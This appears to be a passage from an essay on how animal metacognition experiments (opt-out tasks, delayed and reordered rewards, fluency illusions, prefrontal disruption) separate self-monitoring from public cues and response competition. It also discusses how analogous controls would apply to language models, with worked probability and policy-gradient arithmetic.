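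Ackerman then calculated how closely entropy was related to delegation after controlling for surface features such as the question's length and topic. For the models he tested, the relationship generally remained but was weaker than in the main game. Competition between the delegation token and the answer letters therefore can't fully explain the models' choices.

The relationship may have weakened because response competition produced part of the original effect. Ackerman also suggests that the awkward two-step format may have confused the models. The drop may also be statistical, because he ran the variant only on models that had already done well in the main game, and a group selected for high scores will tend to score lower the next time even if nothing has changed. The monkeys in Brown and colleagues' study also did worse when they chose early, but they had not yet seen the test pictures,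 whereas the models had the full question in both versions.

The variant still doesn't rule out every version of the response-strength account. A strongly favored answer might raise the score of the "answer" token even though the answer itself isn't among the permitted replies. Crystal and Foote need a similar assumption for Hampton's monkeys.

Ackerman also showed models a question and asked how confident they were that they would get it right, using eight ranges from below 5% to above 90%. Compared with the models' decisions to delegate, these ratings were mostly more closely related to the question's surface features and less closely related to entropy. A choice with consequences therefore seems to measure a model's judgment before it answers better than a direct confidence rating does, though surface features influenced the choices too.

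### Hampton's task in a prompt

A researcher might try to give a language model a separate sample by putting one in the prompt. Each trial would be a new conversation, with these steps:

1. The prompt gives a sample, such as "Remember the word *lantern*."
2. Filler text follows, from a few lines to the length of a novel, in place of Hampton's delay.
3. On two thirds of trials, the model replies K to take the test or M to opt out. On the rest, it has to take the test.
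4. The prompt lists four words, and the model picks the one it was asked to remember.

A correct answer earns two points, a wrong one earns none, and opting out earns one. On a tenth of the trials the prompt includes no sample.

Suppose the model always finds the word when there is one and otherwise guesses. If it takes the test on all 100 trials, it gets all 90 trials with a sample right and, on average, 2.5 of the ten without one, for an accuracy of 92.5% and a score of 185 points. If it can opt out and does so on the ten trials without a sample, it gets all its chosen tests right and earns 190 points. Its chosen-forced advantage is 7.5 percentage points, and it opts out whenever the sample is missing, as Hampton's monkeys usually did.

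However, a one-line program could match this by searching the prompt for the words "Remember the word" and opting out if it didn't find them. A person with the transcript could do the same. Any reader can check the prompt, so the missing sample is a public cue, and the model's choices are no evidence that it monitors anything about itself.

The sample was public in Hampton's experiment too while it was on the screen, but it was gone by the time the monkey chose. It could then influence the choice only through what the monkey had retained, which varied between trials that looked the same to an observer. The model's sample is still in the prompt when it chooses. In most language models, a mechanism called attention lets the computation of each new token draw directly on all the earlier text that the model can process at once. Filler adds more text to search but does not degrade the sample.

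Deleting the sample before the choice doesn't solve the problem. If the researcher showed the word in one conversation and gave the test in another, the model would retain nothing of the word, so every trial would be a no-sample trial. In the monkeys' task, the monkeys remembered some samples after the delay and forgot others, and this variation gave them something to monitor.

One way to get such variation is to ask the model to remember hundreds of similar codes, each belonging to a different invented person, and then test it on one of them. If the model made mistakes, the researcher could leave out the no-sample trials and look for a chosen-forced advantage among prompts of the same length that all contain the right code. Some prompts might still be visibly harder, perhaps because two people had nearly identical codes. To check, a second model could read the same prompts and predict the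 first model's errors. If it predicted them as well as the first model's own opt-outs did, public cues would be enough to explain the choices.

Researchers could produce the forgetting themselves in an open model, whose inner workings they can alter. On half the trials, they would block attention to the word *lantern* without changing the text of the prompt. The block would have to apply to the filler as well as to the choice, because filler tokens can pick up information about the word and pass it on. If the model opted out more often on the blocked trials, it would be using a private cue, since the prompt would be the same on both kinds of trial. Crystal and Foote could still describe this as a response to a missing trace.

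## What do delayed and reordered rewards rule out, and what would match them in a language model?

An animal that chooses before it sees the test can't use its own hesitation, but it can still learn from how earlier tests turned out. Smith and colleagues raise the possibility that Natua the dolphin came to find certain tones slightly unpleasant because they had led to timeouts. The two answer paddles would also have become slightly unpleasant when he heard those tones, and he would have touched the third paddle to get away.

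To learn an aversion to particular stimuli, an animal has to link each penalty to the stimulus that led to it. Delaying and reordering the feedback makes that link hard to form.

Reordering rewards matters as well as delaying them. Englund and Beran, in *Studies of Primate Metacognition*, describe memory tasks in which chimpanzees answered at a computer but had to collect their food elsewhere. The food came a few seconds after a correct answer and was lost if the chimpanzee wasn't there in time. The chimpanzees set off before any feedback more often when they had answered correctly. The delay let the researchers see what the animals expected, but each outcome still followed its own answer, so over many trials the chimpanzees could have learned which kinds of answer were rewarded.

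### Four trials, then the food, then the timeouts

Smith, Redford and colleagues (2006), in *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals*, gave humans and two monkeys delayed and reordered feedback. The monkeys saw a display of scattered pixels and moved a joystick to "S" for sparse or "D" for dense, or down to a question mark to opt out. A correct answer earned food, and a wrong one earned a 20-second timeout with a buzzer. The monkeys received these only after each block of four trials, with all the food first and then all the timeouts.

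In an example from Englund and Beran, a monkey answers the first display correctly, gets the second wrong, opts out of the third and answers the fourth correctly. It then receives two pellets in a row, followed by one timeout, and nothing for the opt-out. If it blamed the timeout on the most recent display, it would blame one it had answered correctly.

The monkeys began with blocks of a single trial, which amounts to immediate feedback, but the critical data came from other density ranges. When the successful monkey entered a new range, he briefly got immediate feedback on the sparsest and densest displays. He saw the hard displays only in blocks with rearranged feedback.

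The humans and one of the two monkeys still opted out selectively. The displays fell into 26 bins of density, and "sparse" was correct for bins 1 to 13. But this monkey switched from "sparse" to "dense" at about bin 9, so he usually gave the wrong answer in the bins just below the true boundary. When he didn't opt out, he was right on 95% of displays in bin 6 and only 24% in bin 13, yet he opted out of the two bins equally often. His opt-outs centered on bin 9 and became less frequent on either side.

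If the monkey had been avoiding displays with a poor reward history, he should have opted out far more often in bin 13 than in bin 6. Smith and colleagues found essentially no relationship between how often he opted out at a given density and how often he answered correctly at that density. They describe this as the first time an animal study has separated opting out from reward in this way. Englund and Beran argue that the mismatch could not have occurred if the monkey had based his opt-outs on reward histories. They call it a metacognitive illusion, in which a subject is confident about things it gets wrong.

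The position of the monkey's boundary suggests that he learned little from the feedback about particular displays near it. If he had been able to trace each timeout to its display, he would have found that calling bin 12 "dense" led to many timeouts, and would have moved his boundary to the right, but he didn't. Only one monkey showed this pattern, so we know that a monkey can do this, but not how many would.

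### The dispute over the shifted peak

Crystal and Foote admire the procedure but argue that it does not rule out their explanation. The monkey answered almost perfectly at both ends of the scale, so he must have been strongly attracted to "sparse" at the sparse end and to "dense" at the dense end, and less attracted to either in between. The question mark needs only a low, constant attraction, which they attribute to the same past and indirect rewards as in Beran's study with the circles. The response-strength model then predicts that the monkey will opt out selectively, however the experimenter delivers the feedback.

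The training fits this objection rather well. In the model, the answers get their strength from the extreme displays, and the monkey got immediate feedback on exactly those displays. The model doesn't require the immediate feedback that was withheld for the hard displays.

The model can also reproduce the odd result with bins 6 and 13. On the simulated rat's scale, x runs from 0 for the sparsest display to 1 for the densest. "Dense" still has a strength of exp(-4(1-x)), but a bias against "sparse" reduces the strength of "sparse" to 0.24 × exp(-4x). The two strengths are now equal at about x = 0.32, which corresponds to bin 9. If the opt-out has a strength of 0.1, it is the strongest response when x is between 0.22 and 0.42, a range that also centers on 0.32.

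| Display | "Sparse" | "Dense" | Opt-out | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin 6 | 0.108 | 0.041 | 0.100 | "Sparse," which is right |
| Bin 9 | 0.067 | 0.066 | 0.100 | Opt-out |
| Bin 13 | 0.035 | 0.125 | 0.100 | "Dense," which is wrong |

In bins 6 and 13, the stronger answer only just beats the opt-out, so a small error of perception will often make the animal opt out. That answer is right in bin 6 but wrong in bin 13. The numbers are only an illustration and don't fit the monkey's behavior exactly, but they show that his pattern is evidence against a habit of avoiding poorly rewarded displays, not against competition between responses. Jozefowiez and colleagues suggest the same explanation.

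The two sides also disagree about exactly where the opt-outs lay. On Crystal and Foote's scale of 41 density levels, the true middle is 21, and they put the monkey's boundary at about 16. He also opted out most often at 16, but by their reading the whole distribution of opt-outs lay slightly further toward the sparse end. Smith's team had taken the shift away from the true middle as strong evidence of uncertainty monitoring. Crystal and Foote attribute it to a strong bias toward answering "dense." They concede that the model needs an extra parameter to place the peak exactly, because the opt-outs require a slightly larger bias than the answers do.

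Adding a parameter to explain a small discrepancy in one animal is a weak defense, but the discrepancy doesn't favor self-monitoring either. A monkey that monitored his uncertainty should have been most unsure at his own boundary and opted out most there, not a little to one side. Smith and colleagues describe the opt-outs as symmetrical around the boundary, and if they are, there is no discrepancy to explain. The response-strength model could also produce a lopsided distribution if the strength of the "sparse" response faded more gradually than that of the "dense" response. The opt-out would then be the strongest response over a wider range on the sparse side.

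### Adding unlike tasks

The monkey in the 2006 study moved only from one range of densities to another. In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, Couchman's team gave humans and monkeys a series of different tasks, with delayed and reordered feedback throughout. A monkey trained on sparse and dense displays might next have to judge whether a line was short or long, or whether an ellipse was rounded or flattened. The number of lit pixels was no help in some of these tasks, but both species still declined the hardest trials.

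Unlike Brown's monkeys, Couchman's had no immediate feedback to help them adjust an old habit to a new task. Couchman's team concluded that the opt-outs could reflect a decision process that monitors cognition but doesn't necessarily involve full self-awareness.

A flat tendency to opt out persists when the task or the order of rewards changes, so the two controls don't rule it out, even together. They also don't rule out learning from rewards, since Le Pelley's model reproduced the team's key findings.

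The monkey could still have learned from a rearranged block. If it finished a block without a timeout, every answer it had given was right, and rearranging the feedback didn't obscure that. A monkey that answers all four displays and is right 80% of the time will have such a block 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Among the other blocks, those with a very hard display tend to end with more timeouts than those without one, so a patient learner could still discover which displays made timeouts more likely.

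The method also has drawbacks. Jozefowiez and colleagues find it "pretty amazing" that even one monkey kept working, and doubt that rats or pigeons would. They also argue that withholding rewards until the end makes the reward structure harder to analyze but doesn't eliminate it. Smith and colleagues themselves say that removing feedback from uncertain situations is somewhat artificial, since animals and people learn what they don't know partly through mistakes and penalties. A student who has failed three algebra tests, for example, has good reason to doubt her algebra.

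### Fixed weights and an earlier history of rewards

A language model seems to satisfy this control automatically. If its weights are fixed and each question is asked in a separate conversation, it gets no feedback, whereas the monkeys still got feedback that was delayed and reordered.

The monkey's result was informative because he had never received immediate feedback on hard displays in the new range. A language model, by contrast, may have received a great deal of immediate feedback on hard questions before the experiment. During post-training, a person or a program may grade its answers one at a time, including those that decline to answer, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch. Testing the model later without feedback is like giving Natua immediate timeouts for years and then switching them off for one afternoon, when he would still have whatever habits he had learned.

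Post-training is therefore the model's reinforcement history, and its rewards and penalties shape when the model opts out, much as pellets and timeouts do for animals. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Guessing then never scores worse than declining, so training will discourage the model from declining. Now suppose a wrong answer loses c points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p - c(1 - p) on average, which is positive only when p is above c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should decline whenever its chance is below 50%, and with a penalty of 3 points, below 75%.

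Training of this kind rewards the model for using any clue that helps it estimate p. If it has usually lost points on questions about exact dates, it can learn to decline based on the wording of such questions, just as Natua could have learned to decline based on a pitch near 2,085 Hz. The experimenter can't reorder those rewards afterwards, and an outsider usually has no list of them.

The developer could do better by copying the monkey's training. It would reward opting out question by question only on questions the model nearly always gets right and on questions it can't possibly answer, and keep every question of middling difficulty out of that training. If the finished model then declined the right questions in the middle range, the rewards could not have taught it directly which of them to avoid. The response-strength account would still apply, for the same reason it applies to the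 monkey.

### Feedback in the conversation

A model can also receive feedback as text. If a conversation includes earlier questions and marks, the model may adjust to them although its weights stay the same. A researcher can find out whether this matters by running one set of questions in three versions, each with 40 questions in ten blocks of four:

- In the version with no feedback, the model simply goes on to the next question.
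- With per-item feedback, the researcher reports after each answer whether it was right.
- With block-total feedback, the researcher reports only the number of right answers after every fourth question.

The experiment also needs to check whether feedback can teach the model a cue at all. The researcher could give each question a label that means nothing by itself, "amber" or "blue", and put most of the amber labels on questions that the model got wrong in an earlier test. A few amber and a few blue questions should have equal success rates in that test. If the model comes to decline these amber questions more often than these blue ones, it has learned the cue from the conversation.

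Suppose that happens with per-item feedback, happens less with block totals, and doesn't happen without feedback. If the model's other opt-outs match its errors equally well in all three versions, it didn't need feedback in the conversation to choose them, though they could still come from post-training. The comparison has to be about which questions the model declines, because bad marks may lead a model to decline more questions of every kind.

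Blocks of four questions are too short for this purpose. A model that answers every question with 80% accuracy would get full marks on 41% of its blocks, and full marks show that every answer in the block was correct. With 20 questions per block, this would happen only about 1% of the time. The model can also reread the whole earlier conversation, whereas a monkey at the end of a block has to remember what it saw.

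When the total for a block is three out of four, a model with some information about which of its answers was likely to be wrong could assign the mistake to that answer, and so learn more from the total than a model without that information. Improvement under block-total feedback might therefore depend on the ability the researcher is trying to detect.

Researchers can also state the stakes in a model's prompt instead of conveying them through results, which is impossible with a monkey. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) proposes using signal-detection theory to measure how far a model spontaneously adjusts its decisions to uncertainty and risk, and reports experiments on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. If a prompt raises the penalty for a mistake from 1 point to 3, a model that only declines a fixed list of topics should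 not change its choices. A model that estimates its chance of success should start declining questions where that estimate is between 50% and 75%. However, it could base the estimate on public cues, so the adjustment shows flexibility rather than self-monitoring.

### What reordering does to a learning algorithm

A developer might try to apply the control in post-training, where it matters, by delaying and shuffling the rewards. We can work out what this would do with the standard kind of algorithm.

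In policy-gradient training, a model produces a response and receives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded responses more likely. The reward on trial i is written r_i, and z_i is the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen response, which is the direction that makes that response more likely. With immediate rewards, the update from the trial is r_i × z_i, so a large positive reward moves the weights far in that direction and a negative reward moves them the other way.

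The argument depends on one fact about z_i, which is that its average is zero for any given question. Making one response more likely must make others less likely, because the probabilities always add up to 1. In symbols, if π(a) is the probability of response a, then

Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇1 = 0.

Now suppose the model does k trials, and the algorithm credits each of them with the block's total reward. The update from trial i becomes

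(r_1 + ... + r_k) z_i = r_i z_i + (the other k - 1 rewards) × z_i.

If the trials are independent, the average of r_j × z_i for any other trial j is the average of r_j times the average of z_i, which is zero. So the contributions of the other rewards average out over many blocks, and the expected update is the same as with immediate rewards.

The other rewards add noise. If we subtract the average reward from each reward, as these algorithms commonly do, each of the other rewards contributes roughly as much variance as the trial's own reward. The variance of the update therefore grows by a factor of about k, and the model needs about k times as many trials to learn a cue equally reliably.

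Random shuffling has a different effect. Suppose the algorithm credits trial i with one reward drawn from its block at random, so that each reward goes to exactly one trial. With probability 1/k the trial gets its own reward, and otherwise it gets another trial's, which contributes nothing on average. The expected update is

(1/k) E[r_i z_i] + ((k - 1)/k) × 0 = (1/k) E[r_i z_i].

It shrinks to 1/k of its former size but still points in the same direction. The noise in each trial's update stays about the same, so the model needs roughly k² times as many trials, or 16 times as many with blocks of four.

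Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and opting out earns 0. On one kind of question the model is right 24% of the time, as the monkey was in bin 13, so answering loses 0.52 points on average. The other three trials in the block average half a point each. The table shows the average credit for each choice on this question.

| Feedback | Answering | Opting out | Advantage of opting out |
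|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | -0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Block total | 0.98 | 1.50 | 0.52 |
| Shuffled within the block | 0.245 | 0.375 | 0.13 |

Opting out comes out ahead every time. Delay and shuffling slow down the learning of cues, but they don't prevent it.

The monkeys received all their food before any timeouts, so the order of outcomes was not random. Suppose a simple learner answers all four displays, is right on 80% of them, and credits the first outcome to the first display, the second to the second, and so on. Its answer to the last display changes the last outcome only if the other three answers were all right, which happens 51% of the time. For the third, second and first displays, the figures are 38%, 10% and 1%. The average over the four positions is 25%, again 1/k, but such a learner would learn mostly from the displays at the end of each block.

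The derivation requires that a choice on one trial not affect the rewards on another. In a long conversation where an early mistake leads to later ones, the block total would also give the early choice some credit for those later results. Hard and easy questions don't need to be evenly mixed, because the average of z_i is zero for each question separately.

A policy-gradient algorithm can store each question and response exactly until the reward arrives, but a monkey may have forgotten the first display by the time the food comes. Delay therefore probably interferes with the monkey's learning much more than these factors of 4 and 16 suggest. Psychologists also disagree about which kinds of learning delay disrupts. *Deferred Feedback Does not Dissociate Implicit and Explicit Category-Learning Systems* (Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky, 2019) disputes a 2014 study by Smith's team on whether deferred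 feedback can separate habit-like learning from rule learning.

The arithmetic also shows why making the blocks longer doesn't easily answer Crystal and Foote's objection. The rewards that could teach a subject when to opt out also teach it to tell sparse from dense. Shuffling weakens both lessons by the same factor, so a block long enough to prevent the subject from learning when to opt out will also prevent it from learning the task.

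### Agents with a known history

An artificial agent that learns a task from scratch avoids one of these problems, because the researcher can record every reward it has ever received. In *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025) gave an opt-out task to deep reinforcement learning agents, which are neural networks that learn by trial and error from rewards, and to vision-language models, which take in pictures and text. The systems learned to tell apart two stimuli that varied in similarity. They received rewards for correct choices and punishments for incorrect ones, and they could also decline to choose.

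The team measured how often the systems declined at different levels of similarity between the stimuli, and found "some limited evidence" that the systems monitored their own uncertainty. But similarity is a public cue, and rewards and punishments give an agent a reason to learn it. An agent that had learned the average reward for choosing at each level of similarity would also decline more often when the stimuli were alike. By the derivation above, rearranging the rewards would only have made a policy-gradient agent learn this more slowly.

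Withholding the hard cases from training would be a stronger control. A researcher could train an agent on pairs of very different stimuli and some identical pairs that make declining worthwhile, then freeze its weights and test it on similar pairs it has never seen. The agent would have no reward history for those pairs, but it might still generalize from the identical ones, as Brown's monkeys might have declined whenever all the pictures looked alike. The researcher would therefore also have to check whether the agent's opt-outs predicted its errors among equally similar pairs.

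### Rewarding accurate confidence

Some training now rewards self-assessment directly. Park's training, for example, gave a model a point whenever its yes or no about knowing an answer was correct. A model can earn many of those points from public cues, such as a question's topic. The model that gets 85% of geography questions right and 45% of questions about minor chemists, with equal numbers of each, would earn the point 65% of the time by always saying yes. If it said yes to geography and no to chemists, it would earn the point 85% of the time on geography and 55% on chemists, for an average of 70%.

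A trainer can also reward a stated probability. Under one common rule, the Brier score, a model that states a confidence of q loses (q - 1)² if its answer is right and q² if it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is p, the average loss is (q - p)² + p(1 - p), which is smallest when q equals p. The rule therefore rewards honest confidence, however the model arrived at its estimate.

For the same two topics, a model that always states 65% loses about 0.23 per question. One that states 85% for geography and 45% for chemists loses about 0.19, and one that could tell exactly which answers were right would lose nothing. Most of the possible improvement comes from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones within each topic, where knowing the topic doesn't help. A model that has private cues to its success would score better by using them, so training could strengthen self-monitoring as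 well as cue-reading.

A good score after such training doesn't show which of the two the model has learned. To find out, researchers must test the model on material for which training never rewarded its judgments, such as Park's fictional questions.

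## How have confidence and difficulty been pulled apart in animals?

An animal's confidence can match its accuracy just because the animal recognizes which tests are easy. The same can happen with a language model that distinguishes geography questions from harder questions about little-known chemists.

Suppose a subject gets 95 of 100 easy tests right and 55 of 100 hard ones. It reports high confidence on every easy test and low confidence on every hard one. Its 150 right answers and 50 wrong ones make 7,500 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the right answer got the higher confidence, with each tie counting as half.

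| Right answer | Wrong answer | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | Hard test | 95 × 45 = 4,275 | 4,275 |
| Easy test | Easy test | 95 × 5 = 475 | 237.5 |
| Hard test | Hard test | 55 × 45 = 2,475 | 1,237.5 |
| Hard test | Easy test | 55 × 5 = 275 | 0 |

The credit adds up to 5,750 out of 7,500, for an AUROC of about 0.77. But among the easy tests alone, or the hard tests alone, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50 and the subject's confidence doesn't help predict which answers are wrong.

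A more elaborate measure, meta-d', has the same weakness. In a two-choice task, d' measures how well the subject can tell the two kinds of stimulus apart. Meta-d' is the d' that would produce the observed difference in confidence between right and wrong answers if the subject based its confidence on all the information it used to answer. Metacognitive efficiency is meta-d' divided by d', so a score of 1 means that the subject based its confidence on all of that information.

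This corrects for how good the subject is at the task, but it assumes that all the tests are equally hard. The subject above is right 75% of the time, which gives a d' of about 1.35 if it favors neither answer. It reports high confidence on 63% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. If the tests were all equally hard, it would need a d' of about 2.45 to separate right answers from wrong ones this well. The subject only sorted easy tests from hard ones, but its efficiency is about 1.8, as though its confidence drew on more information than its answers did.

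### Difficulty that the screen doesn't show

An experimenter can make some tests harder in a way that the animal can't see when it chooses whether to opt out. In the 1998 experiment, the monkeys Abel and Baker judged whether a polygon had been among the four they had just seen, and the difficulty depended on the polygon's position in the list. People remember the first and last items on a list better than the middle ones, and Hampton reports that the monkeys did too. They also opted out more often when the polygon came from the middle.

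The experimenters used 101 polygons and assigned them to list positions at random, so no shape signaled a hard test, and nothing on the screen showed which position a polygon had held. An observer who had written down the list would have known the position, so it was in a sense a public cue, but it could affect the monkey's choice only through memory. The response-strength account could still explain the result, because polygons from the middle of a list may leave weaker memory traces and the opt-out appeared alongside the answers.

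Baker's frequent opt-outs on new polygons are more puzzling. He usually judged these polygons correctly, so a history of poor rewards can't easily explain why he opted out. But he wasn't judging his chance of success very well either. He tended to opt out when he had no memory of a polygon, although that is a good reason to answer that it wasn't on the list. Unless he was following his own hesitation, his choices fit a rule of opting out whenever the memory trace is weak. A weak trace often accompanies wrong answers, but it didn't here.

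Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, used a kind of difficulty that depends on two memories at once. Six monkeys saw five pictures in a row, drawn from a set of 6,000. They then saw two of the five again and had to pick the one that had appeared earlier. This was easier when more pictures had come between the two. The monkeys opted out more often when the two had been close together in the sequence, and they were more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on those they had to take.

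The monkeys took about 0.2 seconds longer to opt out than to accept a test, but their response times did not vary reliably with the gap between the pictures (p = .58), so hesitation can't readily explain why they avoided the close pairs. Templer's team also compared pairs from early in the list with those from late in the list, where memories should be stronger, and found no reliable difference in opting out. However, one of those three comparisons narrowly missed significance (p = .051), and six monkeys is a small sample for showing that an effect is absent.

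Even if the team is right that the monkeys weren't responding to how strongly they remembered either picture, the monkeys could still have been responding to how much more one picture attracted them than the other. That difference would be small for two pictures that came close together, and the monkeys could see both while deciding whether to take the test, although they couldn't select one until they had accepted it.

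### Taking a second look

Another approach keeps the test the same and changes what the animal knows. In the tubes task, an experimenter hides food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes while the animal watches and sometimes out of its sight. The animal can choose only one tube, but it can bend down and look through the tubes first. Chimpanzees, orangutans, children and rhesus monkeys looked more often when they had not seen the food go in.

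An onlooker would also know whether the animal had seen the food, so this result alone doesn't require a private cue. The animal might search until it spots food. Or it might be so strongly drawn to the right tube that it doesn't stop to look, which is response competition again. If so, better food should strengthen the pull and reduce looking, but Subias and colleagues report that apes and macaques did not behave this way. In one study, apes looked more when the food was better, even if they had already seen where it was, though they may just enjoy looking at good food. The evidence from free-ranging monkeys is mixed. In *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, some monkeys cut down on unnecessary looking when it took more effort and some looked more when the food was better, but only one did both.

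In 2015 Ben Basile and colleagues tested seven explanations for why rhesus monkeys sometimes choose to see an answer again before taking a memory test on a computer. Six of the explanations involved no monitoring of memory. The monkeys might have followed their own hesitation, learned a fixed routine, reacted to something unexpected, searched out of habit, looked only because no answer attracted them, or used their posture to keep track of the answer. Basile's team found no support for any of the six. The monkeys chose to see the answer again when their memory was poor, whether it had faded naturally or the experimenters had interfered with it, which fits the seventh explanation, that they monitor their memory.

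The seventh explanation was that the monkeys monitored their memory. The results make the public alternatives much less likely, but they show only that the strength of a memory guided the choice to look again. Crystal and Foote would count that as a response to a primary representation, as they do with Hampton's 2001 study.

### Pictures that seem easy to remember

An experimenter can also change how easy a test seems without changing how well the subject does. Psychologists use the word fluency for how easily someone perceives or processes something. In 2008 Rhodes and Castel showed people words in large or small print and asked how likely they were to recall each one. People were more confident about the words in large print but recalled them no better. This is a metacognitive illusion, as was the case of the monkey in the density task that opted out around the wrong boundary.

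*A Similar Basis for Judging Confidence in Monkeys and Humans* (Ferrigno, Bueno and Cantlon, 2019) describes a version for monkeys that Ferrigno, Cantlon and Nate Kornell ran in 2017. A monkey saw a line drawing, had to find it among four, and bet high or low either before or after choosing. Half of the trials used black lines on white, and the other half used light grey lines. The monkeys were equally accurate with both but bet high slightly more often on the black drawings.

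Ferrigno and colleagues also found that, on trials the monkeys got right, they bet high more often on drawings that had more edges or differed more from the rest of the set, even after controlling for response time. Such drawings were also easier to remember, so these cues would usually have helped the monkeys bet correctly.

Ferrigno and colleagues argue that learning from rewards can't fully explain the illusion, because the monkeys lost tokens by betting according to contrast. This argument holds for a learner that has already found out that contrast is useless. But a monkey could have learned that drawings that stand out tend to earn tokens, since complex and unusual drawings did, and then applied the habit to black lines. An associative learner that generalizes this way would make the same mistake, at least until enough losses had corrected it.

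Beran and Friedlein (2025), in *Will Monkeys Wager Differently as a Function of Stimulus Fluency*, found no such illusion. Capuchins and rhesus monkeys saw a picture and, after a ten-second delay, had to find it among four. They bet at either the start or the end of the delay. A high bet brought four pellets for a right answer and a 30-second timeout for a wrong one. A low bet brought two pellets or a 10-second timeout. Making the pictures smaller lowered accuracy from 72% to 69% but had no clear effect on the bets.

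The researchers then mixed colorful clip art with red pointed shapes that looked alike. The monkeys were right on 75.9% of the clip art and 28.4% of the shapes, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Yet 12 of the 15 monkeys bet high on at least 90% of trials, and two bet low on at least 90%. The other monkey, a capuchin named Nala, bet high on nearly every trial when betting after the delay but on fewer than half when betting before it. Her bets varied mainly with the timing rather than the kind of picture.

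The bias may have reduced the monkeys' food only slightly. If each trial took 15 seconds, not counting any timeout, a monkey that always bet high would have earned about 5.6 pellets a minute, compared with about 6.2 if it had bet low on the shapes, which appeared on about 30% of trials. Ignoring the difference between the pictures would therefore have lost it only about a tenth of its food.

Beran and Friedlein prefer another explanation, that placing a bet while holding a picture in memory was too demanding. Hampton likewise notes that a competing mental task worsens monkeys' metacognition. Whichever explanation is right, the monkeys bet high on nearly everything, so we can't learn much from their bets about whether fluency affects their confidence.

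The contrast illusion changed the bets of Ferrigno's monkeys but not their accuracy, so their bets depended on more than how well they remembered the drawing. Someone who thinks monkeys judge their own memory would expect this, because judgments can be wrong. But the contrast of the lines is a public cue, and a monkey can respond to it without representing anything about its memory.

Human confidence also rests on indirect cues, such as how easily an answer comes to mind. According to the direct-access account, people read their confidence straight from memory. The inferential account is that they infer it from such cues, which explains why print size can mislead them. Ferrigno and colleagues point out that people can also monitor themselves directly, so a monkey's use of cues doesn't prove that it can't do the same. But sharing a human illusion doesn't show that monkeys have this ability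 either, since they may share only the use of cues.

### Disrupting confidence but not the answer

If a single signal produced both an animal's answer and its confidence, disrupting that signal should damage both. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* reports an experiment that damaged only confidence. Two monkeys judged which of two pictures had the higher or lower resolution, then kept a hand on their choice while waiting for a possible reward. They did not know how long the wait would be and could give up at any time, so the researchers measured confidence by how long the monkeys were willing to wait.

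The researchers briefly disturbed a part of the prefrontal cortex called area 46d by applying a single magnetic pulse through the skull. A pulse delivered 100 milliseconds after the pictures appeared lowered both monkeys' metacognitive efficiency compared with a sham treatment, but did not reliably change their accuracy, speed or average waiting time. The monkeys waited longer on right answers than on wrong ones after the sham treatment, but not after the real pulse. A pulse delivered after the monkey had answered had no such effect.

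To keep accuracy steady, the researchers adjusted the difference in resolution as the monkeys worked. Trials still varied in difficulty, which could have inflated the efficiency scores. This variation can't easily explain the drop, though, because the range of difficulty did not differ reliably between the real and sham treatments. In one monkey, the difference was fairly close to significance (p = .07).

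The waiting times also depended on more than difficulty. Under the control conditions, as the difference between the pictures grew, the monkeys waited longer when they were right and gave up sooner when they were wrong. A monkey that had only noticed how different the pictures were would have waited equally long whether it was right or wrong.

A noisy impression of the pictures is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose the true difference in sharpness is 0.5 on hard trials and 2 on easy ones, and perceptual errors have a standard deviation of 1. The monkey picks whichever picture seems sharper and waits in proportion to how much sharper it seems. On right answers, the apparent difference averages about 1.0 on hard trials and 2.1 on easy ones. On wrong answers, it averages about 0.6 on hard trials and 0.4 on easy ones, because errors large enough to reverse an easy comparison rarely reverse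 it by much. The waiting times are therefore good evidence of a private cue, but a first-order explanation still fits them.

The experiment also bears on the suggestion that Kornell's monkeys bet according to how slowly they had answered. Slow answers were more often wrong here too, so response time was a useful cue. Normally, though, it had no correlation with how long the monkeys waited, which is direct evidence that monkeys don't always rely on hesitation. After the early pulse to area 46d, they waited less after slow answers (r = -0.195). The researchers suggest that the monkeys relied on response time instead once the pulse had impaired their introspection. The evidence for this is weaker, since the correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variation in waiting times.

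Subias and colleagues cite two other studies in which impairing the prefrontal cortex separated monkeys' judgments from their memory or perception. These findings count against the simplest response-strength account, in which an answer's strength directly sets confidence in it. A defender of that account could reply that the pulse left the monkey's impression of the pictures intact. A monkey has to learn that strong impressions are worth waiting for, and the pulse may have disrupted only its use of that lesson.

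### Being uncertain and knowing it

Josef Perner's distinction between being in a state and knowing that one is in it applies to all of these experiments. A monkey is uncertain if, for example, two answers attract it about equally. It knows that it is uncertain only if it also represents that state. Either the uncertainty itself or the knowledge of it could lead the monkey to opt out, look again or stop waiting.

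Subias and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal studies help here, because the impaired monkeys were in a state of knowing but behaved as if they weren't. They interpret the fluency illusion in a similar way. Both results show that being in the state isn't always enough to produce the right bet. But the other influences on the bet need not include knowledge of the state. In the illusion, one was the contrast of a drawing. Carruthers proposes that uncertainty makes an animal anxious and ignorance makes it curious, and that the animal reacts to these feelings without representing what it knows. A magnetic pulse might weaken such a feeling as easily as it might a judgment about memory.

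Some researchers would count a feeling of uncertainty that guides behavior as procedural metacognition, which requires no concept of knowledge or memory. They contrast it with declarative metacognition, in which a subject attributes a mental state to itself. Perner's distinction matters most for the declarative kind. A monkey could reliably feel uncertain when it is likely to be wrong without thinking about its own mind.

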